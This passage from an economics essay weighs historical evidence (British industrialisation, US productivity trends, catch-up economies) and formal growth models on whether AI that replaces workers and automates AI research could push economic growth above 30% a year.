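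A more serious weakness is that the method uses wages to infer what workers added to output. Real wages barely rose in the late eighteenth century, a stagnation that economic historians call Engels' Pause. Bouscasse and colleagues explain it by rapid population growth, which pushed wages down while rising productivity pushed them up. The older explanation is that employers kept most of the gains. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, describes the hand-loom weavers of Manchester, who worked 18-hour days for collapsing wages after machines took over their trade. If employers paid workers a shrinking share of what they added to output, the wage data would understate productivity growth.

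### From land to labour

Before coal, most energy came from land, which grew fodder for draught animals, food for workers and wood for fires. In 1560 coal supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales. By 1850 it supplied more than nine-tenths, and total energy use had risen 28-fold. Bouscasse and colleagues argue that such an increase would have been impossible without steam power or another energy source that needed far less land.

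Depending less on land mattered because it let population and wages grow together. In the version of their model with changing working days, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually raise wages fourfold if land kept its preindustrial importance, and 18-fold if land had its 1860 importance.

*Explosive growth from substitution* applies this to AI. It argues that towns and early industry grew from 1600 to 1800 but were limited by a shortage of land, and that growth accelerated once steam allowed them to replace land. Labour is the input that limits growth today. If AI could do most of the economy's work, and making and running AI systems took very little human labour, output would no longer depend on population size.

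This story fits the history less well than the summary suggests. Steam, for one, can hardly explain most of the fall in land's importance before the 1830s. Britain had only about 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800 and 160,000 in 1830, and Crafts calls steam irrelevant to most of the economy at that date. Water power remained cheaper for most textile mills until the 1830s.

Burning coal for heat is a better candidate for the early period, because it replaced firewood without needing an engine. Coal already provided half of all energy by 1700, but Bouscasse and colleagues hold the importance of land constant until 1760. If coal was reducing that importance earlier, their method would count the effect as productivity growth. In that case, the escape from land may have begun around 1600, when growth did, and taken more than two centuries.

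Trade also relieved Britain's shortage of land by supplying food and raw materials. When Clark and colleagues removed trade with everywhere except North America from a model of the British economy and its trading partners in the 1850s, real land rents in Britain more than doubled and real wages fell by over a fifth. Some of the fall in s therefore probably reflects the use of other countries' land, which is not an option for the world as a whole.

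Labour also has more varied uses than land. Land mainly supplied food, raw materials and energy, and coal could replace it in energy, one of its largest uses. People do thousands of kinds of work, and a machine that can write software cannot necessarily care for a patient. *Explosive growth from substitution* concedes this point, and adds that demand for labour-intensive services such as health care grows quickly as people get richer. It also concedes that labour's share of income has not fallen much so far in the 2020s.

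A stable labour share is only weak evidence against the forecast. The British estimates show land's importance falling during the acceleration, so they give no reason to expect a large fall in labour's share beforehand. But while the share is stable, current data provide little evidence that the process has begun. As a more direct measurement, the essay proposes adding up the human labour that goes into AI at every stage, from chip factories and power stations to data centres and software. It says nobody has seriously attempted this.

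Even if the analogy holds, it supports a much smaller acceleration than "explosive" implies. Land's importance fell by about half in a century, while output growth rose from just under 1% a year to 2.4%. One reason growth rose no further is that Britain still needed workers, and its population grew by only 1.2% a year after 1830. Machines that do human work could multiply much faster than people, which is a reason to expect a larger effect from AI. The size of that effect depends on how quickly machines can build machines, which we cannot learn from British history, and on how well machines can replace workers, a question studied with formal growth models.

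I put most weight on the direction of the British evidence, which suggests that growth can rise for a long time when a technology loosens the tightest constraint on production.

### Which series doubled at a steady rate

Industrial output after 1800 comes closest to true exponential growth. Broadberry and van Leeuwen find that it grew by 2.87% a year in 1801–30 and 2.91% in 1830–70, so it doubled about every 24 years for roughly seven decades. Steam power grew faster. By Crafts's figures, total horsepower doubled about every 14 years between 1800 and 1830, and about every 12 years from 1830 to 1870, when it reached 1.7 million. Cotton output doubled every 10 years or so between 1770 and 1815, but this is an average calculated from two endpoints, and the rate may have varied in between.

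Total output grew almost exponentially only over shorter periods. It doubled about every 40 years at the rates of 1780–1830, and every 29 years at the rate of 1830–70. Over the whole period from 1700, its growth rate rose with each row of the table. Output per head grew too slowly before 1830 for doubling to be a useful description.

The acceleration looks surprisingly like a hyperbola. Between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last, output rose about fivefold and its growth rate rose 4.6-fold, so the growth rate rose almost in proportion to output, as it would if β were −1. If British output had followed such a curve from 1850, when it was growing at 2.4% a year, it would have reached infinity in the early 1890s.

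Five averages are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and part of the rise came from faster population growth. But the calculation shows that an economy can accelerate in this way for more than a century and then stop. The acceleration was also slow by the standards of the AI forecasts. Britain's economy never came close to doubling every 6.3 years, as in Hanson's industrial mode, and even cotton in its best decades took about ten times as long to double as Binder expects an automated economy to take.

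## Electricity, computing and catch-up growth: what later revolutions did to the growth rate

Britain's growth rate rose for more than a century as it industrialised. The United States, which replaced Britain as the technological leader, has had no comparable rise since about 1870. Its output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a 19-fold increase, while Americans adopted electric light, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), concludes that none of these inventions appears to have changed the long-run growth rate. This steady growth is the strongest historical evidence against expecting AI to change the rate.

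The 2% figure is an average over large swings. Output per person grew by about 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1929, fell by more than a quarter in the Great Depression, then recovered and rose far above its trend during the Second World War. It grew by about 2.5% a year from 1950 to 1973, before most people had used a computer. Growth slowed to 1.8% a year from 1973 to 1995, rose to 2.1% from 1995 to 2007 and has been only about 1.2% since.

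The history of computing gives some reason to doubt that AI will transform growth. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. He still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but only once machines can do the vast majority of the work that still depends on people.

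### Did new technologies raise growth or stop it falling?

Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because they keep improving and have uses throughout the economy. There are two ways to reconcile their importance with a flat growth rate.

Each technology raised growth only for a while. Its effect was tiny when few firms used it, peaked decades later, and faded once most of the firms that could benefit had adopted it. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, suggests that growth may have slowed recently because personal computers and the internet had reached full adoption before AI and robotics were ready. If AI follows the same course, growth will rise for some years and then fall back, leaving the economy larger but growing no faster than before.

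The other reading, associated with Charles Jones, is that growth would have fallen without a series of great inventions, because the gains from each earlier one were running out. AI might then keep growth at 2% for a few more decades, so its contribution could be large without raising the growth rate.

The two readings differ on how fast the economy would have grown without the new technology, which nobody can observe. Suppose firms use AI everywhere in the 2030s and growth stays at 2%. AI has added little to growth if older technologies are still contributing as much as before, but a great deal if their contribution has fallen.

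Neither reading allows for growth of 30%. Both depend on the assumption that AI resembles earlier technologies, which took over some tasks and left the rest to people. People who expect explosive growth dispute this assumption, so the American record is evidence against their view only to the extent that AI also leaves important work to people.

### What steam, electricity and computers added

Growth accounting estimates how much a technology adds to output per worker. It combines two effects: workers have more of the new equipment, and the industries that make or run it become more efficient. Each effect counts in proportion to its share of the economy.

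Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, applied the method to Britain. Between 1850 and 1870, railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year and railway profits were 2.1% of GDP. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.12 percentage points a year. The railways' own productivity grew by 3.5% a year and they produced 4% of output, which adds another 0.14 points. Stationary steam engines added 0.12, bringing the total to 0.38. The table compares steam in Britain with computing in the United States. For computing, Crafts used estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that cover hardware, software and telecoms equipment.

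| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to yearly growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam had its largest effect about 80 years after James Watt patented his engine in 1769. A unit of steam power cost textile mills as much in 1830 as in 1800. Watt's low-pressure engines burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that later high-pressure engines did with 5. But high-pressure engines needed better boilers, which became economical in textile mills only in the 1840s.

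The lag for electricity was about 40 years from the first commercial power stations, according to the economic historian Paul David. Factory owners had arranged their machines around a central steam engine, which drove them through shafts and belts. At first, many just replaced the engine with a large electric motor. The bigger gains came when they redesigned the factory and gave each machine its own motor.

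Electricity's contribution to growth is hard to separate from that of other technologies that spread at the same time. Jones and colleagues estimate that trend growth in American total factor productivity was about 1.5% a year until the 1930s and then rose to about 2%. By that estimate, electricity and everything else that changed in those years together raised trend growth by only about half a percentage point.

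Computers took less time to affect growth. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, argues that their contribution to growth was already relatively large before 1995. Part of computing's lead over steam comes from the way American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. Crafts roughly estimates that this adds a little under 0.2 points to computing's figure. Without the adjustment, computing would still be ahead of steam's best period.

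Kishtainy suggests that AI's effect may also come faster than those of earlier technologies, though three cases are weak evidence of a trend. Because of the lags, weak productivity growth in a technology's first years is a poor predictor of its eventual effect. Firms have to spend heavily on training, software and reorganisation before they benefit, and official statistics miss much of this investment. As a result, standard measures may understate American productivity growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year, according to an estimate reported in the International Productivity Monitor (2026).

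The computing figures support the idea of a temporary boost. American labour productivity grew by 1.36% a year in 1974–90 and 2.43% a year in 1996–2001, and computing's contribution rose by almost the same amount as the total. Everything else added about 0.65 percentage points a year in each period, so computers were not making up for a decline elsewhere. Productivity growth then fell back in the mid-2000s.

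Charles Jones's reading fits the evidence better over a longer period. Computers contributed little to growth in the 1950s and 1960s, yet American labour productivity grew about twice as fast then as in 1974–90, so the older sources of growth must have weakened in between. Crafts also warns that growth accounting cannot show how fast the economy would have grown without computers, because firms might have bought more of other equipment instead.

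Growth in British industrial output per worker fell from 1.5% a year in 1831–71 to 0.8% in 1871–1911, as we would expect if the gains from steam had run out before those from electricity began. But the contribution of additional steam engines to industrial productivity nearly doubled over roughly the same years, so the slowdown did not happen because firms had stopped finding uses for steam.

### Productivity that grows by equal amounts

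Philippon's additive model, in which productivity rises by the same amount each year, closely fits American data since the Second World War. If total factor productivity is set at 1 in 1947, it rises by about 0.0245 a year, which is initially growth of 2.45%. By the late 1980s productivity has doubled, so the same gain is growth of only 1.2%, and by now it is about 0.8%. Output per hour still rises by a larger amount each year, because firms install more machinery per worker as productivity improves. Under Philippon's assumptions, doubling productivity eventually raises output per hour about 2.7-fold.

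He fitted this additive model and an exponential one to data for 1947–83 and used them to predict productivity from 1984 to 2019. Both models fitted the early period about equally well, but the exponential model then predicted far too much growth, while the additive model's predictions stayed close. With data going back to 1890, the exponential model's long-term forecast errors were 25% to 40% larger than the additive model's. Jones and colleagues started with a 90% weight on the exponential model and updated it based on how well the model forecast. The data up to 1960 did not clearly favour either model, but by 2022 almost all the weight had moved to the additive model.

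Philippon's model would produce roughly the swings in growth seen over the past 150 years, even though it seems to contradict the 2% average. Growth was slow before his break around 1930, was faster in the middle of the century, and has declined since.

*Is Growth Linear, Not Exponential?*, an online discussion of Philippon's paper, raises several objections. One is that a straight line with one break has an unfair advantage because it has four adjustable numbers, while an exponential has two. One commenter simulated 133 years of truly exponential growth with random shocks and found that a line with one break consistently fitted the data better than an exponential did.

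The same commenter argues that much of the additive model's success comes from how the two models treat random shocks. In the usual exponential model, shocks grow in proportion to productivity, but American productivity has become steadier in percentage terms. On data since 1955, the additive model was at least 50 times as likely as an exponential model with proportional shocks, but only about twice as likely as one with fixed-size shocks. Evidence from catch-up countries is weaker still, because their growth tends to slow as they approach the leaders, whatever the underlying process.

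Jones and colleagues answer part of this. They allowed the exponential model more breaks than the additive one, and the additive model still did better. Its central forecasts for the United States ten years ahead also had less than half the average squared error of the exponential model's, though this comparison ignores how much uncertainty each model predicted. In a later version, they describe American productivity growth more cautiously as "conditionally additive". Their evidence that growth since the war has been slower than exponential is fairly strong, but they have no theory of when the next break will come or how large it will be.

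For AI, the size of the break matters most. Around the 1930s, the yearly gain in American productivity rose to about three and a half times its earlier level. An equally large break today would raise productivity growth from about 0.8% to nearly 3% a year, and output per hour would eventually grow by about 4% a year. That would be a historic acceleration, but growth would still be far below 30% a year.

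In a review of Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones makes a related objection to the idea of another tenfold rise in growth, arguing that the size of the earlier rise depends on a poorly known ancient growth rate. If that rate was 0.03% instead of 0.3%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth conceivable. The increase of about three percentage points is much more certain, and growth has never risen by anything like 30 points. Davidson accepts that the ratio is sensitive to the ancient rate, but notes that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth in the same way. His reply is a good reason not to rule out 30% growth, though it gives no reason to expect it.

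### Economies that doubled in less than ten years

Some economies that started well behind the leaders or had many idle workers have grown far faster than 2% a year. The table gives rounded figures from official national accounts, which may overstate China's growth.

| Economy | Average yearly growth in total output | Doubling time | Peak growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1955–73 | 9% | 8 years | About 12%, late 1960s |
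| South Korea, 1963–96 | 9–10% | 7–8 years | About 15%, 1973 |
| China, 1978–2010 | 10% | 7 years | About 15%, 1984 |
| United States, 1940–44 | 15% | 5 years | About 19%, 1942 |

Firms in the Asian economies bought or copied machines and methods that richer countries had taken decades to develop. These economies also had a large reserve of labour, since farms employed about two-fifths of Japanese workers in the mid-1950s and seven-tenths of Chinese workers in 1978. High saving paid for factories, which could hire many of these farm workers with little loss to the harvest.

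Rapid growth in output did not require accelerating productivity. Jones and colleagues find that total factor productivity in South Korea and Taiwan rose in roughly a straight line over long periods, even during their economic miracles. The evidence from China is less clear, because its productivity shifted from stagnation to rapid growth around 1980.

Catch-up growth slowed as countries had less technology left to copy and fewer farm workers left to move into other jobs. Japan's growth fell to about 4% a year after 1973, when the oil crisis also hit. South Korea never regained its earlier pace after the financial crisis of 1997, and China now grows by about 5% a year.

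American war production grew faster but drew on different reserves. Aircraft output rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, doubling every year on average, the pace Binder expects of an automated economy. Carmakers switched from civilian cars to aircraft and tanks. One industry can double every year by taking workers and factories from others, but a whole economy cannot, and total output rose by only about 77% over the same period. Unemployment fell from around 15% to around 1% and millions of women took jobs, but by 1944 few idle workers remained and economic growth had slowed to 8%. When the war ended, the government cancelled its orders, and total output fell by more than a tenth in 1946.

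Automated labour would most directly recreate the reserve of farm workers, but it would not run out in the same way, because factories could build more machines to do the work. It would add little idle capacity, except by letting factories that now close at night run around the clock. The leading countries would still have no one to copy, so they would have to invent better methods themselves.

Poorer countries could still catch up. In his reply to Benjamin Jones, Davidson suggests that AI could let everyone consume what people who spend $1 million a year consume now. Average output per person would rise a hundredfold from about $10,000. If this took 18 years, growth would be about 30% a year, even without any new kinds of product. He thinks this would not need much new infrastructure, but that is hard to believe for a hundredfold increase in houses, cars and flights. Some of what rich people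 buy, such as a home in the best part of a city, is scarce by nature.

China's boom gives a rough idea of what plentiful labour can do without other changes. China invested around two-fifths of its output and grew by 10% a year, so each extra unit of yearly output took about four units of investment. At that ratio, an economy that reinvested all its output would grow by 25% a year and double in about three years. To double every year, it would need each unit of investment to add about four times as much output as in China. Building factories instead of the housing and roads that took much of China's investment could close part of that gap. Closing the rest would require machines that produce output equal to their own value much faster than today's do.

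## Growth models in which machines replace workers

China's boom depended on farm workers who could staff the new factories. In an economy without spare workers, each extra machine adds less than the one before, because somebody has to operate it. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily machines can replace workers. When it is below one, the two inputs are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States.

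The table shows how output rises as machines are added in a standard production formula, Y = (⅓K^ρ + ⅔L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where Y is output, K is machines, L is workers and ρ is 1 minus 1/(the elasticity of substitution between them). Y, K and L all start at 1, and L stays fixed.

| Machines | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 2 | Output, perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
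| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.49 | 16 | 34 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no number of machines can raise output by more than 50%. Machines also wear out, so a growing stock needs more and more replacements. Eventually these use up everything the economy saves, and growth stops. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point from history, noting that the capital stock has grown about as fast as output since the Industrial Revolution, but that capital earns only about a quarter of all income. On that basis, 3% growth in capital adds only about 0.75 percentage points to output growth.

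If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 2, output keeps rising as machines are added, and output per machine never falls below a ninth of its starting level. Growth can then continue by adding machines alone, provided that minimum is high enough to replace machines as they wear out. Machines would have to be able to do every essential job, but they wouldn't have to do it as well as people.

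### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek begin with perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL

Here B is a worker's annual output and A is a machine's. If the output is machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

Each year the economy saves a share s of its output and turns it into new machines, while a share d of the old ones wears out. Once machines produce nearly everything, and each adds an amount A to yearly output, their number grows at a rate of sA − d. This rate doesn't depend on how many machines already exist, because the millionth adds as much as the first. Output therefore grows exponentially without any new ideas, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

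The table shows how fast it grows if 5% of machines wear out each year. Growth rates are continuous, with doubling times in brackets.

| Machines one machine can build in a year (A) | Economy saves 20% | Economy saves 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3% (23 years) | 15% (4.6 years) |
| 1 | 15% (4.6 years) | 45% (18 months) |
| 2 | 35% (2 years) | 95% (9 months) |

The first row is close to the current US ratio of yearly output to capital (about $29 trillion to $70 trillion), which American machines achieve only with the help of workers. Trammell and Korinek expect rapid growth unless saving is negligible or A is very low. At a saving rate of 20%, an A of 0.4 is low enough to keep growth at today's pace. Replacing workers therefore leads to explosive growth only if machines can reproduce much faster than today's capital does, or if their owners save far more.

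Automation could raise or lower saving. Better machines raise the return on investment, which encourages saving, but owners who expect to be richer in the future have less reason to save now. Automation also shifts income from wages to capital, and Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly off capital save more of their income.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, argue that automation could undermine its own funding in the early stages by cutting wages, which help to finance investment. They define "breakaway" as the point at which saving from machine income alone can pay for further automation. In their model, more automation can bring breakaway closer even if it slightly lowers output, provided it shifts enough income to the machines' owners. A shortage of saving could therefore delay the process without limiting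 it permanently.

So far we have assumed that A is fixed. Trammell and Korinek expect it to rise, because once labour no longer limits output, researchers gain most by improving machines. If A rises by a constant percentage each year, output eventually outgrows any exponential but remains finite at every date.

In Trammell and Korinek's model, once machines can replace workers in production, growth becomes hyperbolic if machines also contribute even slightly to research, no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find.

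Wages need not fall when labour's share of income shrinks. If machines and workers are perfect substitutes and B is fixed, wages stay constant. When the elasticity of substitution is 2, extra machines still make workers somewhat more productive, and in the first table's example a hundredfold increase in machines raises wages fourfold and output 16-fold.

Another possibility is that machines replace workers in making capital goods, but consumer goods still need people. The number of machines could then grow explosively without a similar rise in living standards. If machines and workers are complements in making consumer goods, consumption grows only as fast as workers become more productive. If the elasticity of substitution between them is exactly one, the borderline between complements and substitutes, each 1% increase in machines raises consumption by a fixed percentage. If that percentage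 is a third of 1%, machines could grow by 45% a year while consumption grew by 15%.

### When land stays fixed

Machines also need land, energy and minerals. Suppose these stay fixed and earn a constant share of income. Growth in output, g, then equals technical progress plus the growth of accumulable inputs multiplied by their share of income, a. In the long run, those inputs grow as fast as output, because the economy makes them out of its output. So:

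g = technical progress + a × g

g = technical progress / (1 − a)

Long-run growth therefore equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income earned by inputs that cannot accumulate. Today capital earns about 33% of income, which leaves 67% for those inputs, so technical progress of 1% a year gives long-run growth of 1% / 0.67, or 1.5% a year. If machines did all the work, capital's share would rise to 95%, leaving 5% for natural resources. The same technical progress would then give growth of 1% / 0.05, or 20% a year.

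That is a huge acceleration, though still below the 30% threshold, and it depends heavily on the small share of income that natural resources earn. If that share were 10%, growth would be 10%.

The formula also gives only the long-run growth rate. It leaves out saving, which largely determines how long the economy takes to reach that rate. Suppose an automated economy starts with today's American ratio of output to capital, saves 20% of its output and loses 5% of its machines each year. Its growth would start at just under 4% a year and take about 85 years to reach 10%. If it saved 50%, it would grow by about 15% a year from the start.

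The constant 5% share is also an assumption. If resources and machines are complements, resources will take a growing share of income as machines multiply. Eventually, output could grow only as fast as people learned to use resources more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek think this is a long way off. The resource share is not rising noticeably, and people use less than a five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface.

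They also note that other inputs replace energy poorly over short periods but much better over long ones. An economy that doubled every few years would have less time for those slower adjustments, so resources could hold it back more than their present share suggests.

### Cheaper computers or dearer workers

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson estimated how much growth would change using a model in which computers at first help people do their jobs and later take the jobs over. Before computers take over, the model gives labour a weight of 25%, computers 2% and other capital 50%. General technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5%, and the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. With these values, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years.

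When machines take over all the jobs, labour's weight passes to computers, which now have 27%. Growth becomes:

(1% + 27% × 35%) / (1 − 50% − 27%) ≈ 45%

The economy then doubles every 18 months. If people kept jobs with a weight of 5%, perhaps because customers valued human service, it would double every 27 months.

Almost all of the acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If they stopped falling, the same formula would give growth of only 4.3%. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware prices halve about every 2.5 years, which would still give growth of about 37%. But machines that do physical work also need bodies, and there is no reason to expect motors and steel to get cheaper as fast as chips.

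Some of Hanson's other assumptions are cautious. He assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output and that faster growth does not speed up invention. He also assumes that machines never wear out and that firms can build them instantly, both of which raise growth.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. Cutting labour's weight from 25% to 24.1% reduced the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and steady growth was no longer possible at 24%. This sensitivity makes the version useless for precise forecasts. Hanson noted that his earlier work on growth modes pointed to about 2025, with large uncertainty, for a change to an economy that doubles every year or two. The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025.

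Automation could eventually pay even if machines never got cheaper. Trammell and Korinek suppose that a robot able to do a worker's job always costs the same. While firms use capital only as equipment for workers, technical progress raises wages but leaves the return on equipment unchanged. Hiring people therefore keeps getting dearer compared with building robots. In their model, robots start to pay when:

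capital per worker > cost of a robot × α / (1 − α)

Here α is capital's share of income. If α is one third, a robot is worth buying once it costs less than twice the capital per worker. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the United States has about $420,000 of capital per worker, so a robot would be worth buying today below about $850,000. If capital per worker grows by 2% a year, this limit doubles every 35 years, and a $7 million robot would become worth buying in a little over a century. The calculation assumes that robots last as long as other capital and cost nothing extra to run.

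The argument requires that such robots be possible at some price and that wages keep rising until firms would pay it. It explains why today's low elasticity does not rule out growth driven by machines later. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), workers and machines can be complements at any given level of automation, but machines take on more tasks as data and capital accumulate.

### How likely is explosive growth?

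Erdil and Besiroglu offer three arguments for growth above 30% a year. AI could speed up research and so create increasing returns. Firms could multiply AI workers quickly even without new ideas. And automating most tasks within a decade or so could produce a one-time gain large enough to push growth above 30% for a while, even if people kept the remaining tasks.

They give specific numbers for the second argument. In a simple growth model, output grows by more than 30% a year if:

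cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They estimate the cost at about $15,000, using 2023 chip prices and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, saving 20% of output would be enough. But if matching the brain takes ten times as much computing, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces.

The calculation also ignores depreciation. If 30% of AI workers and other capital wore out each year, the economy would have to save about 40%. This case is more realistic for chips, since the $15,000 estimate assumes they last three years. Robot bodies would cost extra, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an industrial robot currently costs around $100,000. But they expect computing to become ten to a hundred times cheaper over the next 10 to 20 years, which could outweigh these problems for work that doesn't require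 a robot body.

They then consider nine objections and estimate how likely each is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains are enormous, and cheaper AI is harder to police | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or another input runs short | Energy use could rise about 1,000-fold and built-up land almost 100-fold | 10–33% |
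| Automation takes many decades | It would probably take 40 years at most, and the last tasks add the most | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Statisticians could adapt, and past errors show no consistent bias | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | AI workers could multiply without new ideas | 1–10% |
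| Customers prefer human work | This preference covers too little of the economy | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not raise growth | None of them made labour accumulable | 1–10% |
| Production reaches physical limits | Those limits are very far away | 1–10% |

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the rules on nuclear power, because governments would want AI for its military and economic value. They also point out that from the 1780s to the 1840s England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports, but the technology still spread.

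Their reply about resources is most convincing if the rapid growth is brief. An economy growing by 30% a year becomes a hundred times larger in under 18 years, so it would soon run out of land to build on unless it became more efficient.

Overall, if AI that can do most or all work arrives this century, they rate explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", which means 33–66% on their scale. They consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. If the nine objections were independent, their estimates for each one would imply lower odds, with a 9–57% chance that all nine fail, or about 24% using the middle of each range.

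Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections tend to succeed or fail together, because highly capable AI would help to solve many of the problems at once. This is plausible for resources and research but less convincing for regulation, since more capable AI might alarm governments more.

They regard the agreement among growth models as their most important finding. It shows that rapid growth does not depend on any one theory of research or returns to scale. All these models assume that machines can replace workers, so their agreement is not evidence that this will happen.

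Trammell and Korinek do not estimate how likely this is. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model three possible paths for AI up to 2030. Replacement can be far more limited in this model, and on the most modest path AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. How much work AI can do is an assumption in both models, so evidence about it has to come from elsewhere.

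## Models and measurements of AI improving AI

In Hanson's model, the automated economy doubles every 18 months because computer prices fall at a fixed rate, regardless of what AI systems do. If AI also did the research that makes chips cheaper and software more efficient, prices could fall faster and faster. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. But research tends to get harder as a field advances, so better AI researchers might only keep up with the harder problems.

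Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software. Each time they double the software's efficiency, twice as many of them can run on the same chips, so research effort doubles. Suppose also that each 1% improvement makes the next one β% harder. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones depend on β:

- With β at 0.5, the next three doublings take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, so progress accelerates.
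- With β at 1, each doubling needs twice as much research as the last and gets twice as many researchers, so every doubling takes a year.
- With β at 2, the next three doublings take two, four and eight years, so progress fades.

Solomonoff's toy model is the case with β at 0, because its chips never get harder to improve.

### Adding up the feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues extend this reasoning to an economy with several kinds of research, each of which helps the others. In their model, growth accelerates if:

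fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI performs in one part of the economy: fY for production of goods and services, fS for research on AI software, fH for research on computer hardware, and fA for all other research. Each β measures how quickly one kind of research gets harder, and α is capital's share of income, about one third.

The derivation of the terms starts with a 1% increase in the total amount of work AI can do. That total depends on the number of chips, their quality and the efficiency of the software.

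1. Effort in software research rises by fS%. Since each 1% improvement makes the next one βS% harder, software eventually improves by fS/βS%.
2. Hardware improves by fH/βH% for the same reason.
3. AI also produces more goods and services. Once the economy has reinvested part of the gain, output is fY% higher, and it can afford fY% more chips.
4. Other research improves general technology by fA/βA%. Dividing this by 1−α adds the effect of reinvestment, as in the growth formula for an economy with fixed land.

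The four gains add up to a further increase in AI work. If that increase is larger than the initial 1%, the growth rate keeps rising, and if it is exactly 1%, growth is exponential.

Davidson and colleagues put βS at about 1, βH at 0.2 and βA at 3.1. The condition then becomes roughly:

fY + fS + 5fH + 0.48fA > 1

| What AI automates | Share of tasks at which the sum reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| Production and all research | 13% |
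| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 20% |
| Software research alone | 100% |
| Production alone | 100% |
| Other research alone | Never (full automation gives 0.48) |

Hardware research contributes so much because chips have improved enormously for each extra unit of research effort. Fully automating production is enough to give exponential growth, and any contribution from research then raises the sum above 1, which makes growth faster than exponential, as in Trammell and Korinek's model.

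The low percentages refer to tasks that AI performs in place of people, so a researcher who uses AI for help with every task hasn't automated every task. Crossing the line means only that the growth rate starts to rise, and with a sum of 1.01 nobody would notice the rise for a long time.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, to see how fast the process might go. They assumed that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other part of the economy. The simulated economy reached a singularity, the point at which the formula gives infinity, within six years. With these levels of automation, the sum in the condition is about 1.3. Software research contributes 1, and the small amount of automation in hardware research contributes most of the rest.

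The six-year result depends on full automation of software research, so it isn't a forecast of growth over the next six years. It also depends on research getting harder at the assumed rates throughout. Davidson and colleagues report that the result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. How far the remaining human tasks could hold back the whole economy is a separate question.

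### How quickly research gets harder

If a technology improves at a steady rate, β equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of the technology. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors applied this to computer chips. Research effort rose about 18-fold between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, or roughly 7% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, which gives a β of 0.2. Their figure of 3.1 for American research as a whole comes from the same kind of comparison, using total factor productivity.

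Estimates for software often use r, the inverse of β. It is the number of times a technology doubles when total research effort doubles, so progress in a fully automated field accelerates if r is above 1. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, collects several estimates of r. Its estimate for chess comes from work by Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho.

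| Technology | r | β (1 divided by r) |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Training image-recognition systems | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| AI software as a whole, after adjustments | 1.2 (range 0.4–3.6) | 0.8 (range 0.3–2.5) |
| Chip technology | 5 | 0.2 |

A value of βS near 1 is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, but the evidence can't show whether it is above or below 1. If software research were fully automated, progress would slow down under the chess figure, which gives a sum of 0.8, and accelerate under the image-recognition figure, which gives 1.4.

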